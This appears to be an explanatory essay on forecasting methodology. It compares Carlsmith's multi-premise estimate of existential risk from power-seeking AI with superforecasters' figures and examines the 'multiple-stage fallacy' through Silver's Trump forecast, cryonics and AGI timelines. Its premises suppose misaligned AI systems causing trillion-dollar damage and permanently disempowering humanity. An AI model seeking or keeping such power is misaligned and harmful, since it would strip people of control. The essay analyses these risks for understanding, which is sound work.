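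| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Product of the six figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

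The last two rows differ for the superforecasters because the median of several people's products need not equal the product of their medians. Suppose Ann gives two premises probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and Ben gives them 0.2 and 0.9, so each has a product of 0.18. If Carla gives both premises 0.2, her product is 0.04, and the median of the three products is 0.18. But the median for each premise is 0.2, and multiplying those medians gives 0.04. If Carla gives both premises 0.9 instead, the median product is still 0.18, but the product of the medians is 0.81.

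The product of the medians is the total for a forecaster who gave the median answer on every premise, and there may be no such person. The product can therefore be higher or lower than the median total; it was three times the median total in September 2022 and about a fifth of it in May 2023. Between the two dates the median total rose while the product fell, so anyone who saw only the medians for the six premises would have concluded that the superforecasters had become less worried. Some of the change may be due to new participants rather than people changing their minds.

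The mismatch could also arise because a forecaster's total doesn't have to equal the product of their six figures. Good Judgment's survey asked forecasters whether multiplying gave a significantly different answer from the one they would have given without the stages, and in which direction. Most of the totals from September 2022 match the products. Among the exceptions, one superforecaster gave a total of 15 percent with figures that multiply to 0.4 percent, and another gave 5 percent with a product of 0.007 percent. A third gave a total below the product, 12 percent against 16 percent. The two large gaps are what one would expect if multiplying makes the answer too low, but these forecasters may also have been counting catastrophes that don't follow Carlsmith's path.

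The superforecasters also gave median estimates of a 12 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043, 40 percent by 2070 and 60 percent by 2100. Assuming that AGI exists by 2070, they gave a 6 percent chance that loss of control over it would lead to extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200. Multiplying 40 percent by 6 percent gives 2.4 percent, which is higher than their 1 percent for Carlsmith's scenario but covers 130 more years. They also thought APS systems twice as likely as AGI by 2070, which is harder to explain. The definitions differ, so both figures can be right, but Carlsmith questioned whether they differ enough to account for such a large gap.

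### Where the disagreement lies

The superforecasters' total was 1 percent, compared with Carlsmith's 5 percent, but they were more pessimistic than he was on the first three premises. Their May 2023 medians for those premises multiply to 42 percent, twice his 21 percent. For the last three premises, their medians multiply to 0.5 percent and his figures to 25 percent, about fifty times as high.

After four premises, the two sides were still close. The superforecasters' medians imply about a 10 percent chance that misaligned AI systems will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and Carlsmith's figures imply about 14 percent. They differ most on whether a disaster on this scale would lead to permanent disempowerment, which Carlsmith gave a 40 percent chance and the superforecasters gave 5 percent. To settle this, it would be more useful to study how well governments and companies contain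 serious failures, and whether AI systems could keep power after people had started trying to take it back. More research on when APS systems will arrive would do little to resolve the disagreement.

Some of the remaining gap reflects differences in values, since two people could agree completely about what AI systems will do and still disagree about whether the resulting future would be a catastrophe. But if the superforecasters had given the last premise Carlsmith's 95 percent, the product of their medians would have risen only from 0.2 to 0.5 percent.

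When the results came out in October 2023, Carlsmith wrote that he had moved somewhat towards the superforecasters, but not far. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how much to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people consider AI less dangerous than he does. He was especially reluctant to defer on the last premise, because skill at forecasting events doesn't make someone an authority on ethics.

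### How far the first two premises have been met

Carlsmith's premise about timelines combines several conditions. Hadshar (2023) restates the argument in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* and separates similar conditions into timelines, capabilities, goal-directedness and situational awareness (a system's knowledge that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use). Separating the conditions makes it easier to see which have been met. There is little doubt about the planning condition, since companies already sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. It is harder to say whether any current system meets the full definition of an APS system, because Carlsmith sets no test for strategic awareness and doesn't say how much power a task must bring to count.

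Recent forecasts also support a figure above 65 percent. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports when its panels expect AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. This milestone covers more occupations than Carlsmith's definition requires but sets a lower standard in each, since an APS system has to beat the best humans. Even so, a forecaster who expects AI this capable around 2050 should probably give APS systems a good chance of being feasible by 2070.

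The premise about incentives looks close to settled. In an online argument about Carlsmith's 80 percent estimate for it, one participant said that people were clearly trying to build APS systems already, and offered to bet on the premise with spending of $1 billion a year as the test. Another, who gave it 90 or 95 percent, agreed that buyers would already pay more than $50 billion for a strong APS system, but thought that some other kind of AI might be more competitive by the time anyone could build one. The premise assumes that APS systems are feasible, so today's spending is strong but not conclusive evidence for it.

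If both premises are treated as certain, the remaining figures from 2021 give:

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

This calculation is right for someone who has learned only that the first two premises are true. In practice, people also learn when and how they came true, which can change the later probabilities. The port analyst gave the talks a 0.5 chance of failing after a vote to strike, regardless of the size of the majority. If 95 percent of the dockers vote to strike, the analyst may have good reason to raise that estimate.

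The timing of APS systems could matter in the same way. Carlsmith is hopeful about alignment partly because fifty years is a long time to make progress. If APS systems arrive in the 2020s or 2030s, researchers will have had much less time, and there will be more years before 2070 in which something could go wrong. But researchers can now test their methods on capable systems, and the results might justify more optimism than Carlsmith had in 2021. Raising alignment difficulty to 60 percent would bring the total to about 15 percent, and lowering it to 20 percent would bring the total back to 5 percent.

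## Whether multiplying stages makes the answer too low

In August 2015 the American election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president, which Trump went on to win. Silver's article, "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", listed six stages Trump would have to get through: the early free-for-all, heavier scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the party convention. With a 50 percent chance of getting through each stage he reached, his chance of getting through all six would be 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 percent.

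This forecast was Yudkowsky's main example when he described the multiple-stage fallacy in March 2016. By then Trump had passed four of the stages. A 50 percent chance at each of the remaining two would have given him a 25 percent chance overall, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent. Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate the previous August might have been reasonable. He objects to assuming that a candidate who had passed four stages still had only an even chance at each of the last two.

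That is a fairer test than the final result, since events with a 2 percent probability happen one time in fifty. But by the time Trump had passed four stages, traders had also seen how large his wins were and which rivals had dropped out, so 74 percent isn't exactly the figure Silver should have used in August. Correcting only the last two stages would not have raised the estimate enough, because four stages at 50 percent followed by 74 percent for the rest give 4.6 percent. Silver later thought he should have started at 10 to 12 percent, according to *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016). To reach 11 percent, he would also have needed about 62 percent for each of the first four stages.

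Silver had abandoned the even chances well before March. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) reproduces his later estimates, which rose from 5 percent in September to 12 or 13 percent in early January. No state had voted by then, so at least four stages remained, and multiplying the even chances from August would have given 6 percent at most. Silver seems to have raised his estimates for the remaining stages more after seeing Trump survive the early ones than he had when he only imagined it.

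Silver also pointed out that it is hard to judge a forecaster by a single nomination. One case can show how an error arises, but not how often people make it. Yudkowsky's broader claim therefore depends on his three reasons for expecting the error: people update too little on the earlier stages, avoid extreme probabilities, and leave out other routes to the outcome.

### Updating too little on earlier stages

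Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong candidate has a 0.9 chance of passing each of three stages, and a weak one has a 0.1 chance. The unconditional probability of passing any stage is 0.5, so multiplying unconditional figures gives 0.125. The correct answer is the average of the two cases:

(0.9³ + 0.1³) / 2 = 0.365

The chain rule gives the same answer if the forecaster uses the right conditional probabilities. Each success makes it more likely that the candidate is strong:

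| Stage | Chance that the candidate is strong, given earlier successes | Chance of passing this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

A forecaster may know all this and still update too little, because imagining a surprise is less persuasive than seeing one. Someone who moves only halfway from 0.5 to the correct figures would use 0.66 and 0.695 for the last two stages and get a product of 0.23.

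*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, argues that this problem is worst when people disagree. A forecaster often writes out the stages because somebody else thinks the outcome is likely. If the early stages then happen, that supports the other person's whole way of thinking, including their view of the later stages. The forecaster will find it hard to allow for this in advance, particularly without understanding the other person's reasons.

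*Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021) gives three stages of an AI risk scenario probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, where Carlsmith gave 65, 35 and 20. Someone who thinks the two sets are equally likely to be right should average their products, 77 percent and 4.6 percent, and get 41 percent. Averaging the figures for each stage and then multiplying gives only 28 percent, because it ignores that each stage that happens makes Soares's set more likely to be right.

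The LessWrong post's author also calculated the correlation between the probabilities that Carlsmith's reviewers gave to each pair of premises, and 13 of the 15 correlations were positive. If each had an independent 50 percent chance of being positive, at least 13 would be positive only 0.4 percent of the time. But the correlations aren't independent, because they come from the same few people. The author says to put almost no trust in the result, and wonders whether they would have included it if it had pointed the other way. The data suggest only that people who worry about one premise tend to worry about the others. They can't show that any individual reviewer failed to update.

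Carlsmith suggests finding whatever connects the stages and making it a premise. In Silver's case, that means estimating the probability that Trump is a really effective campaigner, while also allowing for the chance that he wins without being one. In the example with strong and weak candidates, the tree would start with a branch for each kind. Carlsmith found it harder to identify a common cause for AI risk. The difficulty of alignment, for instance, doesn't seem to have much to do with when AI arrives or how well society responds. The best common cause he found was that people like Yudkowsky might be right about AI in general. He was also considering raising his probability of disempowerment, because a world that lets AI do a trillion dollars of damage may be one that handles AI badly.

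### Avoiding extreme probabilities

Small differences between high probabilities matter a lot in a long chain. Six stages at 0.95 multiply to 0.74, while six at 0.85 multiply to 0.38. A forecaster may have trouble telling 0.95 from 0.85 at a single stage, and 0.85 sounds more modest.

Yudkowsky thinks that reading about overconfidence makes this worse. To match the betting markets in March 2016, a forecaster would have needed something like 90 percent for Trump winning enough delegates and 80 percent for the convention. Without the markets, those figures might have sounded rash. Cautious figures at every stage can multiply to an extremely confident total, so research suggesting that people's probabilities are usually too extreme does not necessarily count against Yudkowsky's view.

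Soares applies the argument to Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about every stage will drift towards 50 percent for each, which multiplies to 1.6 percent with six stages and 12.5 percent with three. Carlsmith's estimate lies between the two, and Soares suspects it mostly reflects the method.

Carlsmith's figures don't fit this explanation very well. If drifting towards 50 percent had determined his totals, the three-premise version should have come out about eight times as high as the six-premise one. It was slightly lower, though he already knew one total when he produced the other. Soares made the same comparison with his own estimates and got 77 percent with three stages and 69 percent with six. He had expected the longer list to give a lower number, and took the drop as a sign that he had not fully corrected for the fallacy.

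Pulling estimates towards the middle can also make the answer too high. If the right probability at each of three stages is 0.1 and a cautious forecaster gives 0.3, the product is 0.027 instead of 0.001. So this part of Yudkowsky's argument applies best to chains in which most stages are likely once the earlier ones have happened. Much of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith is about whether AI risk is such a chain.

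### Leaving out other routes

Multiplying stages makes the answer too low if the outcome can happen without one of them. Yudkowsky doesn't think this mattered much in Silver's forecast, although Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention. Carlsmith and Soares disagree about how much risk the paths missing from Carlsmith's premises would add. Carlsmith thinks almost any AI catastrophe would involve most of his premises, and that the other paths therefore can't account for more than half of the risk. Soares would add more for accidental deployment and for scenarios that unexpectedly break one of the conditions.

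People also need to agree on what each premise says before they can judge whether it is necessary. In the online argument, one critic described Carlsmith's 80 percent for incentives as the chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI, but later accepted a correction. The premise is stricter, because it requires strong incentives to build APS systems in particular. The person who made the correction still thought Carlsmith had committed the multiple-stage fallacy, since AI could take over without such incentives.

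Soares has a deeper objection, which is that Carlsmith treats catastrophe as the outcome that needs many things to happen. One could say the same of survival. Perhaps humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Soares gives these 50, 75 and 60 percent as an illustration, not as his own estimates:

0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.225

That leaves a 77.5 percent chance of catastrophe, from figures that sound no less reasonable than Carlsmith's. Carlsmith's positive versions of his argument don't resolve this problem. In them, humanity survives if any one premise fails, so giving each premise a middling probability pushes up the chance of survival.

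Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, makes a similar point with board games, in which players often aim for a position that is likely to win. For AI, such a position would be a world in which no developer will release a system that disempowers humanity. Lifland thinks Carlsmith's stages lead readers to ask whether a particular system will take over, and to forget how many developers there may be. If ten developers each independently have a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all ten avoid it is 35 percent. Lifland's figures for Carlsmith's six premises multiply to 30 percent.

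But a list of ways to fail can distort an estimate too, by making the risk look too high. Six independent ways to fail, each with a probability of 0.05, give a 26 percent chance of at least one failure. If a forecaster puts each at 0.15 instead, the chance rises to 62 percent. The ten developers' outcomes may not be independent. If they use the same alignment methods, success at one makes success at the others more likely, and the chance that all ten succeed could be well above 35 percent.

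In a related reply to Soares, Carlsmith says that humanity might survive even if one or more of the three conditions is missing. If it had a 30 percent chance of surviving in those cases, its total chance of survival would rise from 22.5 to about 46 percent. Soares recommends working out what catastrophe requires and what survival requires, then reconciling the two resulting probabilities, which have to add up to 1.

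### The case for multiplying

The chain rule is a theorem, so the dispute is about whether people can supply good enough numbers. Merging the stages doesn't remove that difficulty. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, which is no more likely if a forecaster writes it as one premise. He thinks an argument should have one premise for each distinct part of the claim, and that AI risk has about three: AI arrives, alignment turns out to be hard, and people fail to deal with it.

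Yudkowsky's most severe criticism was of an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied the chances of everything that would have to go right for cryonics to work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that all his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained, and that the other routes to success he knew of were far less likely. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, whom Yudkowsky expects to add extra stages. Kaufman had wanted cryonics to work, and had chosen the probability at which he would sign up before making the estimate.

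Kaufman conceded that updating on imagined successes is hard, and that his first version had so many "other" ways to fail that they added up to 75 percent. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out another problem. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3 percent chance that freezing someone and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make nearly all the later failures less likely. Correcting about 30 probabilities for possibilities like that would be daunting.

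Kaufman wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. He offered one success, the conversion funnel, which businesses use to estimate how many people will complete a series of steps such as visiting a website, choosing a product and paying. He reported that these estimates work much better than guessing the final rate directly. That is plausible, but a business can measure each conditional rate from its records of the people who reached that step. Someone forecasting a nomination or an AI catastrophe has no such records and must imagine that the earlier steps have happened.

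The other evidence is weak. One participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters multiplied stages all the time. They may well have, but their success doesn't show that multiplying made them accurate. The experiments on decomposition don't establish whether multiplying stages makes the answer too low, and neither does the gap between the superforecasters' total of 1 percent for Carlsmith's scenario and the 0.2 percent you get by multiplying their medians for each stage.

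A later dispute shows how hard it is to avoid the fallacy just by knowing about it. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimated the risk from misaligned AI in five stages:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

The two figures of 0.3 are the chance that ordinary training fails to align AI and the chance that more sophisticated methods then fail too. The blogger knew about the fallacy and said that each figure assumed the earlier failures. Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that saying so isn't enough. The review had also appealed to general uncertainty about each step, and Harms thinks this is how people end up putting middling numbers in a chain. With the same approach, one could give humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving advanced AI in each of the next hundred years and end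 up with a 63 percent chance of extinction over the century.

The second 0.3 may be too low. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than the blogger expected, so better methods are also more likely to fail. Raising that figure to 0.6 doubles the total to about 5 percent. Harms also lists routes that the five stages leave out, including deliberate misuse, which the blogger had separately given an 8 percent probability.

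### A test with ten stages

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten probabilities in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They entered the essay in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10 to 45 percent.

| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
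|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots are available at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
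| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. The ten figures would have to average about 80 percent for their product to reach 10 percent. They deny having used unconditional probabilities, and some of their adjustments raise the total. For example, their 46 percent for chips and power would be much lower if they had not assumed progress towards AGI. Other adjustments lower the total, because they expect AGI to make war and regulation more likely.

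Critics found places where the conditions still didn't fit together. The estimate for war depends heavily on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. But the previous stages assume that chip production has grown massively, with much of the new production possibly outside Taiwan. One of the essay's authors agreed that the estimate might be too closely tied to where factories are now. Another critic argued that better algorithms could make up for expensive hardware, so algorithms and hardware don't each need to meet a separate target. The critic acknowledged that the running-cost estimate already combines the two, but then it is unclear what the separate 60 percent for algorithms covers.

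A third objection was that the essay includes five ways to derail progress and none to speed it up unexpectedly. The critic suggested three possible boosts, each with a 5 percent chance of putting the world back on track. Including them raises the total from 0.4 percent to over 14 percent, and even at 1 percent each the total is about 3 percent. The critic's figures are no better supported than the originals, and adding boosts can distort the estimate just as adding setbacks can. But the 0.4 percent depends on treating every unlisted route as practically impossible.

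By December 2026, about three and a half of the forecast's twenty years had passed without any of the five setbacks derailing AI. If the risks were the same every year, this would raise the chance of avoiding all five by 2043 from 38 to about 45 percent, but would raise the forecast's overall probability only to about 0.5 percent.

Progress in AI could make a bigger difference. AI agents can now carry out long software tasks, so the 60 percent estimate for the algorithms looks low, though no system can yet do nearly every job. The evidence on learning speed is mixed. One of the essay's authors pointed out that self-driving systems were learning more slowly than teenagers despite huge investment. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but they took many years to develop.

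Even if the algorithms and fast learning were certain, the total would rise only to 1.7 percent. If cheap running costs were certain too, it would reach 10 percent. That calculation leaves the figures for robots and chips unchanged, but AI this capable and cheap would help engineers design both and give investors a reason to pay for them. If those two figures rose to 80 percent each, the total would be 24 percent.
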